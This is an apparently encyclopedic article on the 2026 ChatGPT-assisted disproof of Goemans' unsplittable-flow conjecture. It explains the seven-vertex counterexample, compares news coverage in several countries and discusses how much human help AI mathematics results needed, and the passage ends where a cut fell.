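# Media and mathematicians' reactions to ChatGPT's disproof of the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture

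## The conjecture and the seven-vertex network that disproves it

The Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture, which specialists usually call Goemans' conjecture, is a disproved claim in network flow theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how to send goods, data or traffic through a network. Suppose a planner has a scheme in which shipments may be split across several routes. Michel Goemans, a mathematician at MIT, conjectured that the planner could always replace it with a scheme that keeps each shipment whole, without raising the total cost or increasing the load on any road by more than the size of the largest shipment.

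On 22 July 2026 Dmitry Rybin posted on X a network of seven points in which the conjecture fails. The network came out of a conversation with GPT-5.6 Pro, a model that OpenAI offers through ChatGPT. Rybin used four short prompts and published the conversation with the result. According to his web page, he is a final-year doctoral student at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, with a mathematics degree from the Higher School of Economics in Moscow and a Grand First Prize from the 2019 IMC, an international contest for university students. He researches machine learning for combinatorial optimisation, including faster ways to multiply certain matrices. His work is in a related area, though none of the papers he lists on the page is about unsplittable flows.

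The disproof needs no mathematics beyond multiplication and addition, once the terms are clear.

### Shipments that split and shipments that don't

Every problem of this kind has one source, such as a warehouse, and several destinations, called terminals. Each terminal has a demand, the amount it must receive. One-way links, called arcs, connect the points, and each link has a fixed price per unit of goods. In their MIT student project *Unsplittable Flows*, Cho and Wein explain the setting with deliveries of apples, bananas and oranges, and this section also uses fruit.

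Suppose a warehouse owes 10 crates of apples to one shop and 6 crates of bananas to another. The apples can go over a toll bridge or by a free road, but the bananas can only go over the bridge, where the toll is 2 per crate. Sending 5 crates of apples each way is a *fractional flow*, a routing plan in which a demand may be divided among several paths. The *load* on a link is the total amount the plan sends over it, so the bridge has a load of 11 and the free road a load of 5. The plan's cost is the sum of each link's load times its price, which is 22 here.

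If the apples are now packed in one sealed container, the planner needs an *unsplittable flow*, in which each demand travels whole along one path. Only two such flows exist. If the apples take the bridge, its load is 16 and the plan costs 32. If they take the free road, the load is 6 on the bridge and 10 on the road, and the plan costs 12.

D is the largest demand in the network, here 10. An unsplittable flow is *admissible* if its load on every link exceeds the fractional load by at most D. The bridge may therefore take up to 21 crates and the free road up to 15, so both of the planner's options are admissible. The free-road option is also cheaper than the split plan, so keeping the apples together does no harm in this network.

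Researchers compare whole-shipment plans with split ones because split plans are much easier to compute. Computers can quickly find the cheapest fractional flow, even in large networks. Jon Kleinberg, who introduced the problem in 1996, saw that planning whole shipments is much harder because it includes the old puzzle of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For example, if two parallel roads each have room for exactly half the goods, deciding whether a given set of sealed crates fits means solving that puzzle. The puzzle is NP-hard, which means that an efficient general method for it would yield efficient methods for a great many other hard problems. So researchers start with the fractional flow, convert it into an unsplittable one, and ask how much worse the conversion makes it.

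### The 1999 theorem, which is still true

For loads, the damage has a neat limit. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans (1999), in *On the Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Problem*, proved that one can turn any fractional flow into an unsplittable flow while raising the load on each link by less than D. In other words, an admissible unsplittable flow always exists. If x(a) is the fractional load on link a and y(a) the unsplittable load, then some unsplittable flow satisfies

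y(a) ≤ x(a) + D for every link a.

This is the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans theorem, and nothing that happened in July 2026 touched it.

The proof is a procedure that works backwards from the terminals to the source. Whenever a link into a terminal carries enough flow to cover that terminal's whole demand, the procedure moves the terminal back across the link and subtracts the demand from the link's flow. Once no terminal can move, it finds a closed loop of links and shifts flow around it, reducing the flow on links that point one way and increasing it by the same amount on links that point the other way, until either a link has no flow left or some terminal can move again. When a terminal reaches the source, the route it has retraced is the path its goods will take.

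Flow increases only on links beyond which the network no longer branches, and once a link reaches that state, at most one more terminal moves across it. Everything that crossed earlier fitted within the link's original load, so any excess over that load is less than one demand.

No smaller multiple of D would work as the bound, either. Dinitz and colleagues give a network in which every link has room for 1 unit, four terminals need 0.75 each and a fifth needs 1. After the four smaller shipments are routed, each link out of the source has room for only 0.25 more, so the last shipment overruns one of them by 0.75. Larger versions of the same network bring the overrun arbitrarily close to D.

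The procedure does not take link costs into account. Its loop-shifting step moves flow in a direction determined by the network's shape, even onto an expensive link. Skutella (2001), in *Approximating the single source unsplittable min-cost flow problem*, gives a small network in which the fractional flow costs almost nothing but the procedure returns an unsplittable flow that costs at least 1. Reducing the fractional cost further makes the ratio of the unsplittable cost to the fractional cost arbitrarily large.

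### What Goemans added

Skutella's example is a problem for one procedure. It leaves open whether some other admissible flow in the same network is cheap, and Goemans conjectured that there always is one. Stated in full: for every fractional flow x, and for every choice of non-negative prices on the links, there is an unsplittable flow y such that

y(a) ≤ x(a) + D for every link a, and cost(y) ≤ cost(x).

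The theorem is the same statement without the condition on cost.

Some versions of the conjecture are stronger. In *Single-Source Unsplittable Flows in Planar Graphs* (2023), the conjecture is that such a flow exists and can be computed in a reasonable time. The July 2026 counterexample disproved both versions, since a flow that does not exist cannot be computed.

Salazar and Skutella's *Single-source k-splittable min-cost flows* gives an equivalent version of the conjecture that doesn't mention costs: any fractional flow is a weighted average of admissible unsplittable flows. If this is true, the cost of the fractional flow is the same weighted average of the unsplittable flows' costs, so at least one of them costs no more than the fractional flow. The converse also holds, so a counterexample to the conjecture is a fractional flow that is not a weighted average of admissible unsplittable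 flows.

If the conjecture had been true, and someone had found a fast method to go with it, planners could have kept every shipment whole without exceeding twice the capacity of any link or paying more than the cheapest split plan that respects all the capacities. This guarantee would have applied to any network in which every link has room for the largest single shipment, D, because adding at most D to each link at most doubles its permitted load. Researchers worked on the conjecture for years and proved it for some special kinds of demands and networks. As late as October 2025, Swamy, Traub and colleagues (2025), in *Unsplittable Cost Flows from Unweighted Error-Bounded Variants*, called it "a famous conjecture" on which researchers had made only limited progress.

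### Whose conjecture it was, and how old

The press mostly called the conjecture by the theorem's name. A typical example is Life.ru's *Математик из Нижнего Тагила опроверг с ChatGPT гипотезу 30-летней давности* ("Mathematician from Nizhny Tagil refutes 30-year-old conjecture with ChatGPT", 2026), a Russian news item published the day after the announcement. It uses the name "Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture" and gives the conjecture's age as about 30 years.

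Rybin's first prompt already used the name journalists used, asking for a counterexample to the "Dinitz Garg Goemans conjecture", according to the text that *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. The shorthand is understandable because the conjecture is the theorem plus one condition, but it could suggest that ChatGPT overturned something Dinitz, Garg and Goemans had proved. They proved the statement about loads, and the specialist literature credits the conjecture about cost to Goemans alone.

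The age is also off by a few years. Skutella's article, which the journal received in August 2000, states the conjecture in its closing remarks and cites "Goemans (personal communication, January 2000)". Its acknowledgements thank Goemans for pointing it out. Salazar and Skutella cite the same personal communication. The conjecture was therefore about twenty-six and a half years old when it was disproved. If it were thirty years old, it would date from 1996, when Kleinberg had only just introduced the problem. The theorem that the conjecture strengthens wasn't published until 1999.

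### The counterexample

Rybin's network has a source s, three junctions u, v and w, and three terminals t1, t2 and t3. The demands are 15, 10 and 15, so D is 15. Nine links join the seven points. Six have zero cost, and the other three each lead directly into a terminal.

Every terminal has exactly two paths from the source, one costly and one free:

- t1 can receive its goods directly from s at 2 per unit, or for free by way of u and v.
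- t2 can receive its goods directly from s at 3 per unit, or for free by way of u, v and w.
- t3 can receive its goods by way of u and then a link at 2 per unit, or for free by way of u, v and w.

Sending any one shipment whole along its costly path costs 30, the product of its demand and the path's price (15 × 2, 10 × 3 or 15 × 2).

The fractional flow sends most of each demand along the costly route and the rest along the free one. The split is 10 and 5 for t1, 6 and 4 for t2, and 10 and 5 for t3, so the cost is 10 × 2 + 6 × 3 + 10 × 2 = 58. An admissible unsplittable flow may exceed the fractional load on any link by at most 15, which gives the following limits.

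| Link | Price per unit | Fractional load | Limit (load + 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s → t1 | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| s → t2 | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| u → t3 | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| s → u | 0 | 24 | 39 |
| u → v | 0 | 14 | 29 |
| v → w | 0 | 9 | 24 |
| v → t1 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| w → t2 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| w → t3 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

The load on s → u is high because both of t3's paths begin with that link. All 15 units for t3 cross it whichever path the planner chooses, in addition to 5 for t1 and 4 for t2.

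The free paths all run along the same spine, from s to u to v and, for t2 and t3, on to w. That is where the trouble comes from. Ge and colleagues go through the pairs of terminals that might both take their free paths:

- If t1 and t2 both do, the link s → u has to carry 15 + 10, plus the 15 for t3 that always cross it. That is 40, and the limit is 39.
- If t1 and t3 both do, the link u → v has to carry at least 15 + 15 = 30, and the limit is 29. (If t2 joins them the load is 40.)
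- If t2 and t3 both do, the link v → w has to carry 10 + 15 = 25, and the limit is 24.

Each pair of free paths is ruled out on a different link, so an admissible unsplittable flow can use at most one free path. At least two terminals must then use paths that cost 30 each, for a total of at least 60. The fractional flow costs 58, so no admissible unsplittable flow costs as little, and the conjecture is false.

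One can also list every unsplittable flow, since three terminals with two paths each give only eight. Four of them send two or more shipments along free paths and break a limit. The flow that uses no free path is admissible and costs 90. The other three use exactly one free path each and are also admissible, at a cost of 60. For example, when only t1's goods take the free path, the loads on s → u and u → v are 30 and 15, well below their limits of 39 and 29, and every other link is at least 5 below its limit. Admissible flows therefore exist, as the 1999 theorem guarantees, but all of them cost too much.

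Sending every shipment along its costly path would cost 90, and each shipment that switches entirely to its free path saves 30. An admissible unsplittable flow can switch at most one shipment, so it costs at least 60. The fractional flow switches a third of t1's shipment, two fifths of t2's and a third of t3's. Those fractions add up to 16/15 of a shipment, which saves 32 and lowers the cost to 58. In Salazar and Skutella's version of the conjecture, the fractional flow would have to be a weighted average of admissible unsplittable flows. That is impossible here, because each of those flows switches at most one shipment and their average therefore cannot reach 16/15.

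Each of the three overloads exceeds the limit by only one unit. If the rules allowed 16 extra units on a link instead of 15, two shipments could take their free paths and the cost would drop to 30, far below the fractional cost. Even under the actual rules, keeping the shipments whole costs only about 3 per cent more than splitting them, so the network is poor evidence that whole shipments are expensive in general. It still refutes Goemans' claim, which was about every network and every set of prices, because one exception of any size is enough.

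The conjecture fails under both versions of the load condition. The 1999 theorem keeps the increase strictly below D, while the usual statement of the conjecture allows an increase of exactly D. The usual version allows more unsplittable flows, so the conjecture is more likely to hold under it, but it is still false. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture*, disproved both versions in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Afrasyab (2026), in *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow*, had already reported a program, five days after Rybin's post, that works out all the paths from the list of links and checks all eight routings without rounding. It found the six paths described above and confirmed the minimum of 60.

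## What news outlets in different countries reported

Rybin's post of 22 July was only a few lines long but contained most of the numbers that the press printed over the next few days. Zucker reproduces it in *You Should Do a Breakthrough*, a Substack essay from the next day. Rybin wrote that the conjecture is false and that the problem "was open for ~30 years". He said that the fractional flow in his graph costs 58, while any unsplittable flow that exceeds the loads by at most 15 costs at least 60. He ended with a link to the ChatGPT conversation. He didn't say what the conjecture was for or who had worked on it, and he quoted no other mathematician. Journalists had to find that information themselves, and most found little.

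### A crowded month

News outlets were already covering two bigger stories about AI and mathematics. On 10 July OpenAI had announced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem George Szekeres posed in 1973 about covering networks with loops. The company timed the announcement to the public release of its new model, according to the Scientific American article *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026). On 19 July Claude Fable 5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, had given it the problem.

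The Jacobian conjecture is about when a map built from polynomials can be undone by another such map. It is much better known than Goemans' conjecture. Zucker mentions that it was number 16 on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century and has had a Wikipedia page since 2004.

In the week of Rybin's post, larger English-language outlets were covering AI's disproof of a more famous conjecture. Fortune published Roytburg's (2026) *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* on 21 July. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes that conjecture in its headline as the "biggest conjecture" in which AI had yet played a role. Rybin's result was less famous and he announced it himself, which may be why the articles about it are short and contain little original reporting.

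Australian writers also explained AI mathematics to the public that month, but they covered the other two results. *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, published in the Melbourne university magazine Monash Lens, takes its title from Alpöge's offhand announcement on X. Spencer's *AI solves 50 year old maths problem … in one hour!* is about the cycle double cover conjecture. Readers could easily mistake Spencer's article for coverage of Rybin's network, because it also describes ChatGPT settling an old problem in graph theory and uses bus routes to explain it.

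### From X to the news sites

Enterprise DNA, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, reported in its newsletter item *Someone saw a public transcript of GPT-5.6 Pro* that the post reached the front page of Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, with 1,066 points. The post also circulated on r/singularity, a Reddit forum about AI.

By 23 July the story had reached the Russian news. *Российский математик опроверг существовавшую 30 лет гипотезу благодаря ChatGPT* ("Russian mathematician disproves conjecture that stood for 30 years thanks to ChatGPT"), in the Moscow newspaper Vechernyaya Moskva, credits the Telegram channel Mash for the story. The headline refers to a "Russian mathematician", but the summary refers to a "mathematician from Nizhny Tagil", an industrial city in the Urals. The page's address also includes Nizhny Tagil, so an editor may have made the headline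 less specific later.

Life.ru published its article the same evening and kept Nizhny Tagil in the headline. It filed the story under both science and the Sverdlovsk region, where the city lies. The text is vaguer than the headline, describing Rybin only as "connected with" Nizhny Tagil. Life.ru never mentions X and writes that the problem became known from the diploma register of HSE, the Higher School of Economics. This is odd, because a diploma register can confirm that Rybin has a degree but wouldn't contain a counterexample. The reference most likely belonged in the sentence about his education.

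HuffPost Greece published *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών* ("ChatGPT brought down a 30-year-old mathematical conjecture") late on 24 July. The article presents the result as reviving the debate about AI's role in mathematical research. Two days later, PCWPlus, a Hungarian computer magazine's site, published *A ChatGPT megcáfolhatott egy közel 30 éves matematikai sejtést* ("ChatGPT may have refuted a nearly 30-year-old mathematical conjecture").

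| Outlet | Date | How it introduces Rybin | What it reports about the chat | Independent mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life.ru | 23 July | HSE mathematics graduate connected with Nizhny Tagil | "Several short requests" | None |
| HuffPost Greece | 24 July | Co-founder of the AI company Autokernel | Four prompts, under 60 words, about 5.5 hours | "Many experts" in the page's summary, without names |
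| PCWPlus | 26 July | AI researcher | Four prompts, 58 words, about 5.5 hours | None |

After the press reports, the news service of HSE University, Rybin's old university, interviewed him for *AI Enables Researchers to Tackle More Complex and Important Problems*. The interviewer began the first question with what "media reports" had written about his prompts.

### Rybin or ChatGPT in the headline

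Russian outlets reported in their headlines that a mathematician had disproved the conjecture with ChatGPT's help. Greek and Hungarian outlets wrote in theirs that ChatGPT had disproved it, or may have, and didn't mention Rybin until the article text. Like the Russian outlets, HSE University credited the mathematician, writing that its graduate "used ChatGPT to disprove" the conjecture.

A Russian site had an obvious reason to lead with a Russian, and a university with its own graduate. ChatGPT was the only name in the story familiar to readers in Athens or Budapest. These choices are not evidence of a considered view of authorship, but people who saw only the headline would have come away with different ideas of who did the work depending on the country.

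The descriptions of Rybin also suggest different stories. He can be a mathematics graduate, an AI researcher and a company's co-founder at once, so these labels may all be correct, although Zucker's "recent PhD graduate" may be slightly early, since Rybin's web page lists him as in the final year of his doctorate. "AI researcher types 58 words" sounds like an outsider getting lucky, whereas Life.ru mentions that he had already worked on combinatorics, optimisation and algorithms.

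HuffPost Greece includes a more important detail that Life.ru and PCWPlus leave out. Rybin said he had spent many weeks trying to solve the problem before he turned to ChatGPT. He therefore knew the problem well, which readers of the other two articles would have no way of guessing. His account doesn't show that those weeks of work contributed anything to the network.

The headlines also became more cautious as the days passed, even though anyone could check the result. Life.ru's headline of 23 July states the disproof as fact, and only the last paragraph mentions that the counterexample had not yet gone through full peer review or formal verification. HuffPost Greece's headline is equally definite, but the text opens by saying that the problem "appears" to have an answer. By 26 July, PCWPlus was using "may have" in its headline and "possible" counterexample underneath, and said independent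 mathematicians should examine the network before the matter was considered closed.

Nothing had weakened the result in the meantime. PCWPlus applied a sensible rule for AI announcements to a case that hardly needed it, and acknowledged that a direct calculation can check the example. Afrasyab's program, which did that calculation exactly, followed one day later.

### Freight, traffic jams and buses

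PCWPlus explains the conjecture using freight as an example. If it is economical to split a cargo and send the parts by different routes, there should also be a plan in which every shipment stays on one route, costs no more and doesn't overload the network too badly. The example is a good one because it includes both cost and load.

The weakness of PCWPlus's explanation is that it begins with a single cargo, for which the conjecture is true. Suppose a planner splits one shipment over several routes. At least one of those routes costs no more per crate than their average, so the planner can send everything that way without paying extra. No link then receives more than the whole shipment, which is D, so the plan is admissible. PCWPlus does mention "every shipment" by the end of its sentence, but a reader could easily miss that the whole difficulty comes from several shipments competing for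 the same cheap links.

Life.ru doesn't use an everyday story to explain the conjecture. It describes a claim about turning an ideal scheme, in which flow may divide, into a set of real, indivisible routes, at no extra cost and with a limited excess of load. This description is drier than the freight version but more exact. The article notes that planners use such models for transport, logistics and computer networks. It mentions traffic jams only to caution that the discovery offers no ready way to get rid of them.

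The warning is sound, since the counterexample only tells planners that a guarantee they had hoped for does not exist.

Spencer's bus analogy explains much more, although it is about a different conjecture. A council wants every bus route to be a loop and every street to be on exactly two routes. The conjecture is that this is possible on any map without a bridge, meaning a single street whose closure would cut the map in two. The proof gives each street two of eight colours, arranged so that at any junction each colour appears on either none or exactly two of the streets. A bus following one colour can therefore always leave a junction it enters, and must eventually return to where it started. Since each street has two colours, it is on two loops.

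So the bus analogy explains the main idea of the proof as well as the statement. The freight analogy could have done the same for Rybin's network, which is a simpler case. Three lorries each choose between a free road and one with a toll of 30. At least two must pay, because any two on the free roads would overload a stretch they share, so the total is at least 60. Life.ru and PCWPlus both give the figures 58 and 60, but neither explains the 60.

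### Checking the details

The most common error was a slight overstatement of the conjecture's age, which came from Rybin's "~30 years". Life.ru and HuffPost Greece wrote "about 30 years" in their text and 30 in their headlines, and Enterprise DNA wrote "three decades". The documented age is about twenty-six and a half years, so PCWPlus was closest with "nearly 30". PCWPlus also dated the problem to the end of the 1990s, which is right for the theorem but slightly too early for the conjecture. Rounding up was common that week. Roytburg's headline said AI had cracked "yet another century-old problem", though the Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939.

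HuffPost Greece wrongly introduces the conjecture as one of the oldest open problems in graph theory. The cycle double cover conjecture was about 25 years older and was still open until twelve days before Rybin's post.

The coverage handled the difference between the theorem and the conjecture better than its use of the joint name would suggest. None of the three main articles claims that the 1999 theorem was disproved. Only PCWPlus explicitly distinguishes the two, explaining that the researchers proved the result about exceeding capacities in 1999 and that the related conjecture about costs had remained open. Life.ru uses the joint name without mentioning the theorem, but it correctly describes the conjecture, including the condition on cost.

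PCWPlus makes a mistake when explaining why one example is enough. It writes that, according to the conjecture, the undivided solution can never be more expensive. Goemans claimed only that at least one admissible whole-shipment plan is no more expensive, even if many others are. Rybin's network disproves the conjecture because no admissible plan costs 58 or less. Finding one plan that costs 60 or 90 would not have been enough.

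Life.ru and PCWPlus both include the limit on load when they give the two costs, which are 58 with splitting and at least 60 without it. The comparison would be false without the limit, because all three shipments could then take their free paths and the total cost would be zero.

#### The wandering "breakthrough"

The wording of Rybin's prompts varied across reports in four languages. Zucker's title, *You Should Do a Breakthrough*, evidently echoes Rybin's slightly unidiomatic English. Life.ru reported that the model failed to produce a full solution at first, and that Rybin then urged it to "make a breakthrough" and finish the search. HuffPost Greece places the phrase in the first prompt instead and uses a Greek word that means "discovery". In the later HSE interview, the request was to "make a scientific breakthrough".

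Life.ru and HuffPost Greece disagree about the order of the messages, unless the phrase occurs in more than one of them. Zucker's transcription of the first message begins with "Construct", so at least the Greek version doesn't reproduce its opening. PCWPlus paraphrases the exchange, reporting that Rybin asked for a refutation of the conjecture, saw partial results, and told the model three times to continue.

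Rybin named the conjecture and asked ChatGPT for a counterexample, so he chose both the problem and the form of the answer. Describing this as a request to make a scientific breakthrough makes it sound as if he let ChatGPT choose what to discover.

HuffPost Greece added a mistake in a summary that the site labels as AI-made and possibly inaccurate. According to the article, the model received four "short" prompts and worked for about five and a half hours. The summary's first point omits the prompts and describes the model's processing as "short", though the next point gives the five and a half hours correctly. The summary also includes the claim that "many experts" expect AI tools to become indispensable to mathematicians, without identifying any of them.

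#### What the result was good for

Life.ru does not promise better traffic, but it misstates the practical lesson. It writes that algorithm developers will now have to allow for the fact that moving from an ideal calculation to real routes sometimes unavoidably adds cost or load. They already had to allow for extra load, because even the 1999 theorem lets a link's load rise by almost D. The news of 22 July was only that, even with that allowance, a planner may have to pay more than the split plan costs.

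Enterprise DNA makes much larger claims, which have little to do with networks. It states in its headline that somebody read the transcript and within hours started five parallel copies of Devin, a coding agent, to look for more open problems. The company admits in the text that it could not confirm this, but it still treats the "pattern" as proven, warns firms that rivals can now copy a discovery within hours, and recommends the sort of monitoring system it builds. The article's figures for Hacker News are useful, but the rest is advertising, and its only evidence for the speed of copying is the unconfirmed story of the five agents.

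### The missing mathematicians

Neither Life.ru nor PCWPlus quotes a mathematician other than Rybin. In coverage of the cycle double cover conjecture the week before, Howlett asked Noga Alon of Princeton about the problem. Alon called it a well-known conjecture that had received considerable attention, and found it surprising that the proof was short. Even from these brief comments, a lay reader can see that the problem mattered to people in the field and what was unexpected about the solution.

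Readers of the articles on Rybin's network learned that the conjecture was old, but not whether many mathematicians had worked on it or it had been largely forgotten. Specialists could have settled this quickly, since Swamy and colleagues had called the conjecture famous only nine months before. Obvious people to ask were Goemans and Skutella, the latter of whom first put the conjecture in print.

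PCWPlus reports Rybin's view that mathematicians will still have jobs, and explains that a search for one counterexample suits a system that can try many possibilities for hours. Both points are reasonable, but they come from Rybin, who made the discovery, and the article includes no other opinion.

Life.ru and PCWPlus also left out the network's three demands and nine links, although both told readers that the result still needed checking. With those numbers, a reader could have gone through the eight possible routings on paper. HuffPost Greece did embed Rybin's post. Life.ru illustrated its article with a picture that its editors had made with ChatGPT.

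## The view that AI models can now settle open problems with little human help

The most enthusiastic readers of Rybin's published chat concluded that the work had hardly needed a mathematician. Zucker made this case the day after the announcement, writing that "there is no meaningful domain knowledge that he needed from his PhD". He allowed that Rybin's background probably helped him choose the problem. But he thought "anyone with enough tokens" could do the same for every open problem in mathematics. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and AI companies charge by the token.)

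According to this view, people no longer need expertise to solve open problems, only a list of problems and money to pay for a model. In this case, Rybin's four messages named the conjecture, asked for a counterexample and urged the model to keep going, but they contained no idea for building one. The model was a commercial product that anyone could pay to use. A reader can check all eight routings by hand, so nobody had to take Rybin's or ChatGPT's word for the answer.

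Rybin's earlier work on the problem fits this view fairly well. He had the training and had spent many weeks on it without finding the network, and the prompts contain very little of whatever he had learned.

Zucker's essay opens with the Jacobian counterexample, which is also easy to check. Claude Fable 5 found a map that sends three points, including (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can undo that, since it would have to send one point back to three places. Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm where the points go, though confirming that the map meets the conjecture's conditions takes some calculus. Several independent mathematicians have verified the result, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

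### Amateurs

Alpöge and Rybin are both trained mathematicians, so to show that training was unnecessary, Zucker turned to Matty Hempstead, an Australian computer science graduate who had posted a few hours earlier. Hempstead gave ChatGPT a link to *Written on the Wall II*, an online list of conjectures generated by a program called Graffiti.pc. He asked the model to pick an unsolved one and find a counterexample, so he didn't choose the problem himself, which was the one contribution Zucker had credited to Rybin. Hempstead then took a nap, and afterwards he announced that Conjecture 91 was false.

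Hempstead's post is weak evidence because nobody seems to have published a check of his counterexample. A disproof of Conjecture 194 from the same list is much better documented. According to *Lean-Certified Infinite Counterexamples to Written on the Wall II Conjecture 194* (2026), Beeley's disproof entered a public collection of formalised conjectures on 7 August. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, certifies an infinite family of counterexamples. But the paper's author was actively involved, using OpenAI's Codex for exploratory computation, algebra checks and the Lean code, then reviewing and editing the material.

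Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, is a stronger example of an amateur. He used ChatGPT Pro to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the AI used a method no human had thought of.

Abramov (2026), in *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture*, recalls that Rybin's phrase "Do a breakthrough" became a meme on Twitter and made him wonder whether he, a self-described "math noob", could solve something too. He published what he believes is a Lean proof of a 50-year-old conjecture by John Conway. It passed the mechanical checks of Palomar, an online registry, and he invited readers to refute it. The conjecture is about omnific integers, the whole numbers of a system that also contains infinitely large numbers. Conway conjectured that if four omnific integers satisfy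 ab = cd, they can always be factored as a = ef, b = gh, c = eg and d = fh, where e, f, g and h are also omnific integers. With ordinary whole numbers, for example, 6 × 10 = 4 × 15 factors this way with e = 2, f = 3, g = 2 and h = 5.

Abramov spent a month of his free time and what he calls a "boatload" of tokens on the proof. "Little human help" can mean little expertise or little work, and his case supports the view only in the first sense. Zucker's essay conflates the two because Rybin's prompts and Hempstead's nap were both so short.

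AI companies were also eager for examples. The same week, Elon Musk announced that xAI's Grok 4.5 had found a counterexample to another computer-generated conjecture, Graffiti 284, in minutes. Kalak notes in *Grok 4.5 helps disprove 30-year-old mathematical conjecture* that mathematicians had yet to evaluate it. On the day of Rybin's post, Jared Zoneraich had the coding agent Devin work on similar problems, which is apparently the source of Enterprise DNA's unconfirmed story of five parallel agents. Critics objected that other companies' models had done the work. That affects which company deserves credit, but Zucker's argument only requires that the models be for sale. The lack of confirmation is a bigger problem for the argument than the critics' objection.

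### The cycle double cover proof

Zucker's caution that AI's breakthroughs were "concrete and easily verified counterexamples" already understated them. Twelve days before Rybin's post, OpenAI had announced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which applies to infinitely many networks and so could not be proved by a single example.

OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* credits the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The model took just under an hour, with 64 subagents (copies of the model working in parallel), according to the AI news site The Decoder.

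Spencer's bus analogy covers the end of the proof, where the loops follow from the colours. The hard part is choosing two colours for every street so that each colour appears on either none or two of the streets at each junction.

The proof starts with a standard reduction to networks in which three links meet at every junction. In the 1970s Kilpatrick and Jaeger independently showed how to label every link with three binary digits, never 000, so that the labels at each junction, added digit by digit with 1 + 1 = 0, sum to 000. For example, the labels at a junction might be 100, 010 and 110.

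The eight colours are the strings from 000 to 111. They are easy to assign at a single junction. For example, links labelled 100, 010 and 110 can take the pairs {000, 100}, {100, 110} and {000, 110}, respectively. Each colour in use then appears exactly twice, and the two colours in a pair always differ by the link's label. But the junction at a link's other end may give it a different pair. Adding the same three digits to every colour at a junction can change the pairs while keeping the pattern there intact. The question is whether one can choose such a shift for every junction so that every link has the same pair at both ends.

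This turns the problem into a system of linear equations in zeros and ones. Such a system has no solution only when some combination of its equations gives 0 = 1. The proof rules this out by counting the ends of the links used in any combination where the unknowns cancel. The other side of the combined equation is 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. Each link has two ends, so the count is even and the combination can't give 0 = 1.

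The whole argument takes two pages. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester quoted by The Decoder, called it "a very nice proof" that someone could have found in the 1980s. He suspects that people tried the natural labelling, saw the linear algebra fail, and gave up because they had expected to fail. An AI model keeps trying small variations. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Howlett that once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts and students may spend less time on it. He expects more "supposedly 'hard' problems having 'easy' solutions". Noga Alon remarked on how short the proof was and said that AI tools "are already changing" mathematical research significantly.

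People quickly checked OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. Within ten days of the announcement, Geelen (2026) rewrote the argument in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, which already calls the result a theorem and ends with "Checkmate!" In *The cycle double cover theorem*, the graph theorist Carmesin writes "yes, the proof is correct" and lists several independent Lean versions, including one he wrote with two colleagues.

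Oum (2026), in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, presents a version of the proof suitable for advanced undergraduates and sets out its consequences. One is Bondy's conjecture that a well-connected network with n junctions and three links at each needs at most n/2 loops for a double cover, with a single exception that has four junctions. Lai, Yu and Zhang had already proved this for any such network that has a double cover, and the new proof shows that they all do. It also shows that eight families of loops are always enough. Mathematicians still don't know whether five are enough in general, though *Graph Puzzles III.1* (2026) contains a proof for networks that have three links at each junction and a single loop that touches every link.

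Mathematicians could therefore use this result straight away. It was the best evidence for the view in July 2026, better than the examples in Zucker's essay.

### How much help the model had

OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"* is far longer than anything Rybin typed. The company's staff told the model to assume that a complete proof existed and not to return partial results. They told it not to tell most agents about the favoured approach, so that they wouldn't all pursue the same promising idea that might fail, and to keep a list of the ideas being tried. The model was to spend "at least 8 hours" before considering giving up.

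Sutherland described most of this as scaffolding to make the model put in the effort, and Rybin's requests to continue served much the same purpose. But some of OpenAI's instructions required knowledge of the subject. OpenAI told other agents to check every candidate proof for mistakes such as closed walks that repeat a link and so aren't loops, reductions that create a new bridge, and arguments that rely on an unstated assumption equivalent to the conjecture. Whoever wrote that list probably knew how earlier attempts had gone wrong.

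The staff did not tell the model which approach would work. They mentioned flows and algebra, which the proof uses, but only in a long list that also included embeddings and inductions. They did tell it that the conjecture was true, and Rybin likewise asked only for a counterexample. Telling a model which answer to look for is real help, but it is easy to replace, since somebody with no opinion could run the search in both directions for twice the price.

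Earlier mathematicians provided a good deal of help. Bloom traced the main ideas back at least to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, and criticised OpenAI for not mentioning it. OpenAI's bibliography includes Jaeger's survey and the work on labels, but not that paper. Bloom's account counts against the view that the model invented its strategy, but not against Zucker's claim, which is only that the user needn't supply one.

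On 16 September, Epoch AI added the label "human + AI" to *Open Problems*, its collection that tracks which problems AI has solved. Epoch had previously credited AI only with results it reached completely autonomously and had credited humans with everything else. The change followed several cases in which people had actively steered a model to a solution they probably wouldn't have reached without it.

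### The failures nobody counts

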